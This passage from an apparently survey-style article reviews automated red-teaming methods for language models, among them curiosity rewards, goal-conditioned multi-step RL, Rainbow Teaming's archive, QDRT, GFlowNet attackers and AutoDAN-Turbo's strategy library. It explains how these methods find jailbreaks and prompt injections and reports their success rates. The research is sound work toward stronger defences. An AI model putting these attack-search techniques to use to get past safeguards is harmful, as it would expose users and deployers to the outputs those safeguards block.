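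On film reviews, the curiosity attacker drew about as many toxic responses as the other trained attackers, with more variety in wording and embeddings. On instructions, it had more variety and also drew more toxic responses. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective instructions are harder to find, so exploration helps more there.

Simpler changes worked less well than the novelty terms. A higher KL weight increased variety but reduced success, and more random sampling increased variety by less. On its own, the entropy bonus slightly improved success and embedding variety but didn't change variety of wording. The wording reward alone improved both kinds of variety, and all the terms together produced the most variety.

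In eight of nine sample attacks on Dolly, the attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning asked how men differ from another group. The attacker rewarded for varied responses repeated the same crude question in eight of its nine. The curiosity attacker's nine examples were all different, though at least five were about sex. This attacker also sometimes wrote unfinished sentences, which Dolly tended to continue instead of treating as instructions.

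Hong and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which had given no toxic responses in its developer's published test. The curiosity attacker found 196 prompts that the judge counted as successes. But the four examples in the main text look like false alarms. In one, Llama 2 politely explained that a question about the life of a Chinese cook made no sense, and the judge gave this reply an 88% probability of being toxic. Novelty rewards may make such errors more common, because they push the attacker toward unusual text that the judge was not built for.

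The paper also compares this result with a small trial in which 16 people wrote 100 prompts and never got a response rated above 50%. That is weak evidence that the attacker was better than people. If the Llama 2 run used 40,000 attacks, like the other instruction experiments, its success rate was about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time.

### Varied goals and a separate reward for each

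OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to get variety and success from different parts of the system. They first had a language model produce a wide range of goals, then trained an attacker to achieve them.

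For prompt injection, GPT-4 Turbo listed thousands of irrelevant things that a hidden instruction might make a model do, such as telling the user they had won a car. For jailbreaks, a language model extracted goals from a dataset of people's attempts to provoke a chatbot. Each goal came with a criterion, such as "mentions winning a car", which the researchers turned into a yes-or-no question for a judge. The reward was the probability that the judge gave to "yes". Using a separate criterion for each goal made it possible to train on prompt injections. No general judge would work for these, because a link in a response may be what one user asked for but a sign of a successful attack on another.

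Each goal also came with a simple example attack, which usually failed. The attacker received a higher reward if its first attempt was close to this example in embedding space. Because the examples were varied, this helped make attacks on different goals differ from each other.

The attacks still tended to share a style. In one pair of examples, the attacker requested a satirical opinion piece for two quite different goals. The researchers therefore gave the attacker five attempts per goal during training. Before each new attempt, it received its earlier attacks and learned whether they had succeeded. From the second attempt onward, the reward included

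R_div = 1 − the highest style similarity to any earlier attempt

Using the highest similarity avoids the averaging problem, since an exact copy of any earlier attempt gets a reward of 0 before rescaling.

To measure style, the researchers removed the part of each attack's embedding that represents the goal. They built a matrix P that projects onto the space spanned by the embeddings of the example attacks in a batch. The style embedding of an attack p, whose full embedding is φ(p), is φ(p) − φ(p)P.

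Suppose an embedding has four numbers, the first two for the goal and the last two for the style, and the first attack's embedding is (4, 0, 3, 0).

| Second attack | Embedding | Ordinary distance | Style distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal, new style | (4, 0, 0, 3) | 0.36 | 1 |
| New goal, same style | (0, 4, 3, 0) | 0.64 | 0 |

With the ordinary distance, the attacker would get more reward for changing the subject than for changing its approach. Removing the first two numbers reverses this. Real embeddings behave much like the example. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured similarities between attacks on 50 AdvBench goals. In one comparison, the average similarity was 0.649 for attacks with the same goal and different strategies, and 0.347 for attacks with the same strategy and different goals. Three other combinations of embedding model and strategy list gave the same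 pattern.

Beutel and colleagues multiplied their rewards for success and novelty, whereas Hong and colleagues added theirs. Multiplication makes it hard for an attacker to get a high reward from novel attacks that fail. For example, an attack that scores 0.05 for success and 0.95 for novelty has the same sum as one that scores 0.5 for each, but its product is about 0.05 instead of 0.25.

### The trade between success and variety

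In the jailbreak experiment, attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 made ten attempts at each of 654 new goals against GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's moderation classifier determined whether each attempt succeeded. The table gives averages over the ten attempts, and higher diversity scores mean more variety.

| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
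| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% ± 5 |
| Curiosity (Hong et al.) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% ± 42 |
| Goal rewards, one attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% ± 5 |
| Several attempts, overall novelty | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% ± 9 |
| Several attempts, style novelty | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% ± 13 |

The attacker rewarded only for success wrote nearly the same thing every time. The full method's success rate was 17 points lower, but its style diversity was more than nine times as high. Rewarding novelty in style instead of overall novelty raised style diversity from 0.38 to 0.48. Success also fell by seven points, but that could easily be chance because each figure averages only three training runs. The loss in success disappeared when attackers had ten tries per goal and only the best counted, with both the success-only attacker and the multi-attempt attackers reaching 100%.

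The curiosity method's success rate varied too much between runs for its average to mean much. Beutel and colleagues also compared each attack only with those from the last ten batches, so their version of the method may have been more likely to return to old attacks than Hong and colleagues' version, which kept the full history.

The assigned goals contributed less to these results than they appear to in the table. Responses met the attacker's goal only 15% of the time when it had one attempt in training, and 3% when it had several. Most of the responses counted in the 86% and 79% were therefore flagged by the moderation classifier for some other reason. The classifier supplied half the success reward, and Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker often concentrated on that half and largely ignored the goal.

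Prompt injection is a better test because an attack could succeed only by meeting the goal. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, with a style diversity of 0.78. Training with one attempt raised success to 32% and lowered style diversity to 0.56. With several attempts and a style reward, success was 35% and style diversity 0.62, both slightly higher than with one attempt. Rewarding overall novelty instead gave the highest success rate, 42%, but the lowest style diversity, 0.50.

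### How attackers game novelty rewards

An attacker can earn a novelty reward by rewording an old attack without changing its strategy. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in two recent prompt-injection attackers. Rewards for different wording, distant embeddings or higher entropy did not stop the attackers from reusing a strategy, because they could earn those rewards by rephrasing sentences or inserting unrelated text. Beutel and colleagues likewise thought the curiosity attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though they appeared varied on the usual measures.

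Measures of attack variety can hide narrowing because they resemble the reward. Hong and colleagues rewarded attacks for low word overlap and distant embeddings, then used the same two properties to measure variety. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tracks narrowing with attack diversity retention, which also depends on embedding distance. Wang and colleagues argue that such measures may miss changes in attack style and type of harm, so they sort attacks by both and keep the best in an archive. Other researchers train attackers to sample attacks in proportion to the reward each attack earns.

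An attacker can also make its prompts seem new by adding odd text. Hong and colleagues penalised gibberish in the instruction tasks, using a separate classifier to detect it. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could increase its diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they reduced the reward for long attacks by up to half. Short additions can still escape this penalty. In one of their examples, where the goal was to make the target model name the capital of Australia, the style-rewarded attacker's tenth attempt made much the same request as its first, with a meaningless phrase at the end.

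Song and colleagues also remove the goal from the embedding, to stop attackers from earning novelty rewards by changing the subject. They give novelty rewards only to attacks that pass a success threshold, and add a reward for strategies that are rare among the current attempts. On three newer models, their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest baseline. However, a judge picks the strategies from a fixed list, so an attack that uses none of them can earn the embedding reward but not the strategy reward.

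Even a well-designed novelty reward may lose its effect during training. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that embedding-based rewards for differing from past attacks increase variety at first but work less well as training continues. This may be partly because the rewards average similarity over the whole history. If the history contains 10,000 attacks, adding a hundred copies of a new one makes up only about 1% of it, so the attacker can repeat itself for a long time before the average similarity rises much. *Active Attacks* likewise reports that attackers trained for diversity often settle on a few kinds of attack once they have found some with high rewards.

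Hong's two measures remain in use in altered form. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) compares new successful attacks only with earlier successful ones and converts a similarity of s into a penalty of (11/6)^s − 1. The penalty is 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at a similarity of 1, so it is disproportionately larger for near-copies.

A novelty reward can also make training less reliable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding a diversity term improved variety and success on unfamiliar goals in some runs, but in others training collapsed and produced very poor attackers. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were still slightly more varied than those of the best trained models.

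## Archives and sampling methods that keep many attacks, 2024–2025

An attacker trained with a novelty reward has to balance success against variety, and it can earn the reward by rewording old attacks. Two methods from 2024 make variety part of the search instead. One sorts attacks into a grid, where each attack competes only with others of its kind. The other trains the attacker to write many different attacks, each with a frequency roughly proportional to its reward.

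### A grid of attacks

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, took their grid from MAP-Elites, a 2015 evolutionary search method that looks for the best solution of each kind rather than a single winner. Their archive has ten rows for types of harm, such as fraud or cybercrime, and ten columns for attack styles, such as role play, slang, misspellings or a false claim of authority. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination. One round of the search has four steps:

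1. The program draws a parent attack at random from the archive and separately picks a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current attack is weak.
2. A language model rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the new cell's type of harm and once to fit its style. The program discards the result if the wording is too close to the parent's.
3. The target model responds to the new attack. A judge compares this response with the one that the cell's current attack drew, and votes several times with the two responses in both orders.
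4. If the judge finds the new response more harmful, the new attack takes over the cell. No other cell changes.

The last step preserves variety. Under FLIRT's scoring rule, a strong new attack could replace a weaker one regardless of the approach either used. In the archive, a very effective role-play attack can't replace a mediocre slang attack, because the archive never compares the two.

Rainbow Teaming also discourages repetition through the way it chooses cells. It uses the same kind of exponential weighting as DeepMind's few-shot method but favors low ratings instead of high ones, so it is about 3,000 times as likely to choose a cell rated 0.1 as one rated 0.9.

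An attack from one cell can still be useful in another, since a role-play attack that works for fraud may need only small changes to work for cybercrime. Samvelyan and colleagues tested the value of this reuse across cells by removing it from two versions of the program. One version wrote every attack from scratch, and the other rewrote attacks only within their own cell. Both had less success against Llama 2 than the full method.

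They also tried replacing the judge's comparison with a numerical score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Attack success rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4, which suggests that the search had learned to exploit the classifier. The archive also soon stopped changing, because no new attack can beat one that already has the maximum score, a limit that comparisons don't have.

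### Coverage and QD-score

Two numbers commonly summarise an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that contain an attack. The QD-score, short for quality-diversity score, is the sum of the judge's scores for all the stored attacks, so an empty cell adds nothing. Suppose a small archive has two types of harm and three styles, and the judge scores attacks from 0 to 1:

| | Role play | Slang | Hypothetical |
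|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.4 | empty |
| Privacy | 0.7 | empty | 0.2 |

Four of the six cells contain an attack, so coverage is 67%. The QD-score is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.2, out of a possible 6.

If the attacker writes another role-play attack for fraud and it scores 0.8, the archive rejects it, even though it is stronger than three of the four attacks already stored. If the attacker writes a slang attack for privacy that scores only 0.1, the archive accepts it because the cell is empty, and the weak attack may be useful later as a parent. Adding it raises coverage to 83% and the QD-score to 2.3.

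Neither coverage nor QD-score counts successful attacks. If a score above 0.5 is a success, this archive contains two. An archive with a score of 0.4 in every cell contains none, but it has 100% coverage and a QD-score of 2.4.

### Rainbow Teaming's results

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 rated 92% of the archived attacks successful against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 98% against Mistral and Vicuna, two other open models. All four are small models from 2023 and 2024, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

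The rates also cover only the attacks kept in the archive. Each round processed a batch of at least 16 attacks, so a run produced at least 32,000 candidates for 100 cells, an average of at least 320 per cell. A 92% rate after that much selection is closer to an ASR@k with a very large k than to the success rate of a typical attempt.

The search could also settle on any goal within each type of harm, which makes success easier. Samvelyan and colleagues ran a harder test with 100 specific goals from the JailbreakBench benchmark, writing ten attacks for each goal and sampling four responses to each attack. Llama Guard classified 66 attacks on 41 goals as successful, while the benchmark's own classifier identified only eight, on seven goals. With the same attacker model and twice as many attacks, PAIR had 14 successes on 11 goals according to Llama Guard and one according to the benchmark's classifier.

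A full grid can still contain very little variety, because one attack may fit several cells and the program can fill them with near copies. The filter that compares each attack with its parent lowered self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1, from 0.79 to 0.42. It also lowered the share of archived attacks that succeeded from 99% to 92%.

On average, attacks were half as successful on other models as on the model they were developed against, but this varied widely between pairs of models. Attacks developed against Llama 3 succeeded 82% of the time on Mistral, while attacks developed against Mistral succeeded 10% of the time on Llama 3 and 1% on Llama 2. Attacks collected from a weak model therefore provide little information about a stronger one.

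To make Llama 2 more resistant to attacks, the researchers ran the search against it 15 times and fine-tuned it to refuse 1,200 of the 1,500 attacks this produced. The success rate of the other 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model's scores on two tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point. But when the researchers ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the attacks in the new archive succeeded. The 300 test attacks were a much easier test than a new search because they came from the same grid and the same original target model as the training attacks.

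### Training attackers to fill the grid

Rainbow Teaming produces a list of attacks by prompting a language model, without training it. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT), which uses the grid to train attackers that can keep writing new attacks afterwards. Their grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 types of harm and 11 styles. The styles are Rainbow Teaming's ten plus the plain request.

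At each training step, the attacker receives a type of harm c and a style s, and writes an attack x to match. Its reward is the average, over the target model's responses y, of

p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y)

The first factor is the probability that the response shows the requested type of harm, the second is the probability that the attack uses the requested style, and r is the harmfulness score. For example, if the instruction is to attempt fraud with slang but the attacker reuses a role-play attack that usually works, the judges might rate it 0.9 for harmfulness, 0.9 for fraud and 0.05 for slang, which gives a reward of 0.04. A weaker attack that uses slang, rated 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, would get 0.36. Rewording the role-play attack doesn't help, because the style judge still classifies it as role play.

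QDRT also trains four attackers, each on its own share of the styles. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles. The attackers take turns, and each receives the remaining style it already writes most often. An attacker that has started writing more hypothetical scenarios can then specialise in them while the others cover the rest.

Many training methods store past attacks so that the attacker can learn from them again, and the archive also serves this purpose. An ordinary store discards its weakest attack when full, so one successful style can gradually replace the others. QDRT gives each cell its own store, where a new attack can replace only the weakest one. In a smaller experiment, both these separate stores and the rewards for specific cells increased coverage and the QD-score.

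The table shows the QD-score, out of 154, followed by coverage. A GFlowNet is an attacker trained to sample in proportion to reward. QDRT also trains its attackers this way.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32 / 40% | 53 / 66% | 60 / 46% |
| Reward for success only | 64 / 58% | 64 / 58% | 81 / 68% |
| GFlowNet | 80 / 74% | 77 / 75% | 101 / 80% |
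| Supervised training by cell | 64 / 75% | 66 / 83% | 101 / 82% |
| QDRT | 102 / 96% | 94 / 98% | 130 / 98% |

On Llama 3.1, the average QD-score per filled cell was about 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for the GFlowNet, so QDRT's advantage there came from filling more cells, not from stronger attacks. Much of the coverage also came from telling the attacker which cell to aim for. Supervised training with those instructions, before any reinforcement learning, already covered at least as many cells as the GFlowNet.

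The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less even because QDRT started from examples that PAIR had improved, while Rainbow Teaming started from the raw ones. Rainbow Teaming also places each attack in the cell for the requested style, whereas Wang and colleagues use the style that a judge identifies. Some of Rainbow Teaming's attacks may therefore have landed in the same cell and left others empty.

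QDRT's attackers trained on ratings from the same style judge that later sorted their attacks, which could have inflated QDRT's scores. Wang and colleagues checked this by having another model relabel the attacks by style. QDRT's scores fell to 96, 92 and 117, but the GFlowNet's fell too, to 72, 74 and 92.

### What a grid can miss

The relabelling used the same 11 styles, so it couldn't show whether they were the right ones. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation of their method, and Wang and colleagues note that a different set could change the scores. The grid has no column for a strategy nobody has thought of. The rewriting model might still produce one by chance, but the program would file the attack under another style and might later replace it with an ordinary attack of that style.

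A grid can also exaggerate variety. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the archive to agents that use tools such as email and a file system, with a grid of eight types of harm and eight styles. It notes that an attacker could fill most of the grid by presenting the same sequence of tool actions in different styles, so it also counts the distinct sequences that caused harm. Its search found an average of 21.8 such sequences per environment, compared with 12.8 for a search modelled on Rainbow Teaming.

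*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups attacks by the similarity of their text instead of using a grid. This removes the need to choose categories, but attacks with similar wording may use different strategies, as the two book-club attacks show.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, changed the aim of training instead. Suppose only two attacks are possible, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. An attacker that maximises its average reward will always write the first. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

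π(x) = R(x) / Z

Z is the sum of all the rewards, here 1.2, so the attacker writes the first attack 75% of the time and the second 25%. This keeps the weaker attack in use without a distance measure or a list of styles.

Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible text, so training has to estimate Z while it adjusts the attacker. For each attack, it reduces the error

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

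If Z is 1.2 and the attacker writes the first attack 90% of the time, the error is about 0.03 for the first attack and 0.84 for the second. Training therefore corrects more strongly for the second attack, which the attacker writes too rarely. Both errors reach zero when the attacker writes the first attack 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time.

The reward that Lee and colleagues used has two parts:

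R(x) = t(x)^(1/β) · π₀(x)^(1/γ)

Here t(x) is the judge's probability that the response is toxic, averaged over several responses, and π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model would write the attack. Including π₀(x) keeps the attack's language natural. The constants β and γ set how sharply each part separates good attacks from bad ones.

This is closely related to the older objective with a KL penalty, whose ideal attacker generates each attack with probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). The two formulas are the same if r is the logarithm of t and γ is 1. Much of the practical difference probably comes from how the attackers learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses attacks generated by the current attacker, so once the attacker stops generating a certain kind, it gets no more feedback on that kind. A GFlowNet can learn from any attack. Lee and colleagues took about half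 of their training attacks from a store of earlier ones, and often changed the randomness used to generate the rest.

### Why the attacker needed a second stage

The constant β is hard to set. Suppose that, besides the two attacks above, there are 1,000 very weak ones with a toxicity of 0.01 each, and that all 1,002 attacks are equally natural. The table shows how often an ideal GFlowNet would generate each kind.

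| β | Toxicity 0.9 | Toxicity 0.3 | The 1,000 weak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 0.002% | almost 0% |

When β is too high, the attacker writes mostly weak attacks because there are so many of them. When β is too low, it writes almost nothing but the best attack. The right value depends on how many attacks of each strength exist, which nobody knows in advance.

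Models trained to refuse make this harder, because very few attacks earn a high reward. Against Gemma 2B, a small Google model with such training, only 11.6% of the GFlowNet's attacks succeeded. The naturalness term can also cause trouble. Lee and colleagues show three grammatical attacks with nearly perfect toxicity scores, two of which received a far lower total reward because the starting model assigned their wording a low probability.

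But the GFlowNet had found many good attacks during training, even though it rarely generated them by the end. Lee and colleagues saved every attack that passed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then went back to the starting model and trained it to imitate them. This supervised stage gives every saved attack equal weight, so small differences in reward no longer matter. The success rate on Gemma 2B rose to 85.2%. For Llama 2, the extra stage took about two hours, after nearly 42 hours for the first.

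The result depends on having varied successful attacks to imitate. The researchers collected 9,021 attacks on Llama 2 that passed the thresholds using the GFlowNet, but none using Hong and colleagues' novelty reward. Hong and colleagues' own successes on this model were scored by a different judge, and at least some appear to be false alarms.

### Other target models and Turkish

Lee and colleagues tested whether 1,024 attacks from the attacker trained on Gemma 2B also worked on ten other models. Success ranged from 23% on the largest Llama 2 to 77% on a newer version of Gemma 2B. An attacker rewarded only for success did better on Gemma 2B itself, succeeding 98% of the time, but it wrote almost the same attack every time. That attack worked 91% of the time on Mistral and never on the other nine models. In a separate test, 65% of the attacks from an attacker trained on Llama 2 worked on GPT-4o.

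The saved attacks can also shorten the work on a new target model. The researchers replayed the attacks saved from Gemma 2B on five other models, kept those that worked on each one, and repeated only the supervised stage. The retrained attackers succeeded more often than the original attacker on the same models. This method could still miss weaknesses that Gemma 2B didn't share.

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Turkish. The attacker was a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, and the target was the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. When trained only to imitate example attacks, the attacker succeeded 8% of the time. After the GFlowNet stage and the final supervised stage, it succeeded 79% of the time, and the average similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

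The Turkish attacks succeeded more often than the English ones but were less varied. When Ozcam and colleagues sent both sets to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the English attacks remained about as successful, while the Turkish ones succeeded much less often. The researchers suggest that the lack of variety caused this drop. That is plausible, but the larger model may also be better at recognising harmful requests in Turkish.

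The choice of judge also changed the result. In Turkish, training with Llama Guard produced more successful but less varied attacks than training with another classifier, Qwen3Guard. In English, the opposite was true.

Both papers measure variety by the distance between embeddings, which mostly reflects topic. Their sample attacks are mostly plain requests for different harmful things. A GFlowNet may therefore find many topics on which a model fails while trying only a few strategies.

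### When the reward favours weak attacks

A GFlowNet reproduces errors in its reward function. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that toxicity classifiers can give meaningless text scores of about 0.2 to 0.3. An attacker trained only to maximise reward would tend to move on to higher-scoring text. A GFlowNet is trained to keep generating some lower-scoring text as well, and there are vastly more meaningless strings than working attacks. When Kwon and colleagues used the classifier's score alone as the reward, the GFlowNet found no successful attacks.

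Stable-GFlowNet makes three changes. It compares attacks in pairs, so training needs only the ratio of their two rewards, not an estimate of Z. It ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise. It also gives no reward to an attack whose least likely words look like gibberish. To test the method, the researchers had each attacker write 1,024 attacks on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, grouped the successful ones by embedding, and counted the groups.

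| Method | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 92% | 3 |
| Novelty reward | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The original GFlowNet had the highest success rate, but its roughly 960 successes fell into only 18 groups. The comparison appears to leave out the supervised stage that Lee and colleagues added, so it probably underestimates how well their full method performs. *Active Attacks* addresses the same lack of variety by periodically training the target model to refuse the attacks found so far. This lowers their reward and pushes the attacker to look for different ones.

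Kwon and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the target model to refuse each method's attacks, then tested every method on every copy. On the copy trained with Rainbow Teaming's attacks, Rainbow Teaming succeeded less than 2% of the time, but the original GFlowNet still succeeded 64% of the time and Stable-GFlowNet 83%. On the copy trained with the original GFlowNet's attacks, Rainbow Teaming succeeded 0.3% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to Rainbow Teaming's grid, which confines it to the topics and styles chosen at the start. The 64% figure is rough, with a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs, compared with two points for the 83% figure.

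## Strategy libraries searched by the target's response, 2024–2025

An archive stores finished attacks but not the failed attempts that preceded them. When Rainbow Teaming adapts a role-play attack about fraud to cybercrime, the rewriting model must infer which part of the text made the attack succeed. In late 2024, researchers began to store the strategy itself, as a short description that applies to any goal, along with the situation in which it had helped.

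A strategy that gets past a flat refusal may be useless against a model that is already half complying. The book-club chatbot's "I can't discuss the ending" and "I shouldn't say, though the greenhouse chapter repays a second look" call for different next moves. If a list of successful strategies also includes the target model's responses, an attacker can look up what worked after a response like the one it just received, rather than only what worked in general.

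### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its library

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, describes a method that uses the target model's response to search a library of attack strategies. It involves four language models. An attacker model writes attacks and the target model responds. During the search, a scorer rates each response from 1 to 10 in half-point steps. A summariser compares attempts and describes the strategies behind them. The method needs only the text of the target model's responses.

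The paper defines a strategy as text that raises the score when the attacker adds it, so finding one requires comparing two attempts. In a warm-up stage, the attacker makes up to 150 unguided attempts at each of 50 goals. The program then randomly picks two attempts at the same goal. If one scored higher, the summariser receives both attacks and both responses and has to explain the improvement. It writes a name and a one-sentence definition for the strategy, and the program stores them with the better attack as an example. The summariser also sees the names and definitions already in the library, and should return an existing entry if one fits.

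Suppose an attacker asks the book-club chatbot directly for the murderer's name and scores 1, then asks for a reader's diary entry and scores 6. The summariser might name the strategy behind this gain of 5 "reader's diary". The program embeds the chatbot's response to the direct question, the weaker attempt, and uses the embedding as the strategy's search key. A later attacker that gets a similar response is in the same position as this one just before its score rose.

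After the warm-up, the library keeps growing during ordinary attacks. The attacker goes through 400 HarmBench goals five times, and the summariser compares each attempt with the one before it.

The gain is a rough measure of a strategy's worth. An attack that scores 9 has a gain of 8 if the program happens to compare it with an attempt that scored 1, but only 2 if the other attempt scored 7. Two attempts can also differ in several ways, and the summariser has to guess which one mattered. In the paper's worked example, the successful attack refers to an earlier conversation that never took place, but the summariser's definition is about imagining a future one. Such mistakes may not be common. When five people matched 20 attacks to strategies, choosing from similarly worded alternatives, their agreement with the summariser was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement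 and 1 for perfect agreement.)

Liu and colleagues say that the method discovers strategies from scratch, without human help or a predefined list. However, the summariser's instructions include 40 named persuasion techniques it can use as labels, such as storytelling and time pressure. The attacker doesn't receive this list and can try anything, but the summariser may label an unfamiliar approach with a familiar name.

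### One search, step by step

Suppose the chatbot has just given its hint about the greenhouse chapter, and the library has six entries. The names and numbers here are invented.

| Strategy | Response before the improvement | Similarity | Score gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarians' debate | Hinted at a chapter but withheld the name | 0.91 | 6 |
| Reader's diary | Praised the ending without details | 0.88 | 3 |
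| Suspect by suspect | Ruled out one character | 0.84 | 4.5 |
| Crossword clue | Offered to discuss themes instead | 0.79 | 1 |
| Sequel pitch | Refused outright | 0.55 | 7 |
| Quiz night | Answered a different question | 0.40 | 5 |

To select two strategies, the program first retrieves twice as many entries, the four whose responses are most similar to the target's. It then ranks these four by gain and keeps the top two, the librarians' debate and suspect by suspect. The sequel pitch has the largest gain in the library, but the search excludes it because it followed an outright refusal, which is not among the four most similar responses.

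What the attacker receives depends on the highest gain among the retrieved strategies:

- **Above 5:** The attacker gets only that strategy, with its definition and example, and has to use it. Here that is the librarians' debate.
- **Between 2 and 5:** The attacker gets all the retrieved strategies in this range and may combine them. This would happen if the debate had gained only 4.
- **Below 2:** The attacker gets the strategies as a list of things to avoid, and has to come up with something else.
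- **No strategies:** The attacker is free to try anything. This happens on the first attempt at every goal, when there is no response to search with, and whenever the library is empty.

The search has no minimum similarity, so it always returns something once the library has entries. Without the librarians' debate, the sequel pitch would be among the closest four and win with its gain of 7, even though its similarity is only 0.55.

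### Results on older models

The target models all date from 2023 and 2024. With the 7-billion-parameter Gemma as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo's average attack success rate (ASR) on eight of them was 56.4%, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the attacker, the average rose only to 57.7%, but ASR on GPT-4 Turbo reached 88.5%. These figures come from HarmBench's classifier, not the scorer. In a wider comparison, ASR ranged from 100% on the small open model Orca 2 to 1.6% on Claude 2.1.

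Many of the successes were probably of little practical use. The responses averaged only about 0.25 out of 1 for quality on StrongREJECT, though this was nearly twice Rainbow Teaming's 0.13.

The main test also used the same 400 goals that the attacker had already gone through five times. At least 300 come from HarmBench's test set, which is not supposed to be used for tuning. Each library entry contains an example attack, so the attacker might have retrieved an old attack on the same goal. Such reuse seems to explain little of the result, because success fell by less than 4% when Liu and colleagues used goals from other datasets.

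Once the library was complete, a successful attack took an average of 6.7 responses from the target model, compared with 52.6 for PAIR and 51.7 for TAP. These averages leave out failed attempts and the responses used to build the library. The next table shows ASR during the learning stage against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, with each method given the same total number of responses across all 400 goals.

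| Responses used | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.5% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| 6,000 | 16.5% | 14.7% | 24.7% |
| 10,000 | 21.5% | 24.4% | 46.0% |
| 50,000 | 21.5% | 24.4% | 63.8% |

With ten responses per goal, the library made little difference. Against Gemma, AutoDAN-Turbo was even behind PAIR at 6,000 and 8,000 responses. But PAIR and TAP had stopped improving by 10,000, while AutoDAN-Turbo was still improving at 50,000. If a library takes 50,000 responses to build and then saves about 46 on each successful attack, the savings offset the responses used to build it after roughly 1,100 successes. A team testing many models on many goals could reach that number, but a team testing one model on 50 goals would not.

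Reusing a library on other models further spreads the work of building it. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies by attacking the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then used it unchanged on six other models. The attack success rate was 27.5% on the original model, 41.3% on the largest Llama 3 and 48.0% on Gemini Pro. The strategies weren't specific to Llama 2, although the higher rates probably mean that the other models were easier to attack.

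The researchers then let the library grow while attacking each model. With the original attacker, it stayed at 21 strategies on all seven target models, and ASR changed by at most 0.3 points. With six other attackers, it grew to between 23 and 35 strategies, and ASR rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points. The library grew only when the attacker changed, which suggests that a library is limited mainly by the strategies its attacker can generate.

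Adding human-designed strategies can help once an attacker model stops finding new ones. With the larger attacker, Liu and colleagues waited until 3,000 attempts had produced no new strategy, then added seven from published papers. The library grew from 56 strategies to 70, and the attack success rate on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4%. With the smaller attacker, the final rate was 81.9%, but the paper gives the starting rate as 73.8% in one place and 83.8% in another, so it is unclear whether the rate improved.

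These experiments compare larger libraries with smaller ones. They don't show how well the same attacker would do with no library at all.

### What happens without a memory

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that keeping a record of past successes helps. The system stores attack methods as programs instead of written descriptions. It starts with PAIR and three other human-designed methods, and can apply several to the same request in sequence.

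A language model chooses which method to apply next, using a memory of past requests and the methods used on them, the methods already tried on the current request, and each method's running success rate and cost. The memory also tracks which sequences of methods work best. For a new request, the program uses embeddings to find similar past requests and the methods that worked on them. AutoDAN-Turbo instead searches by the target model's response.

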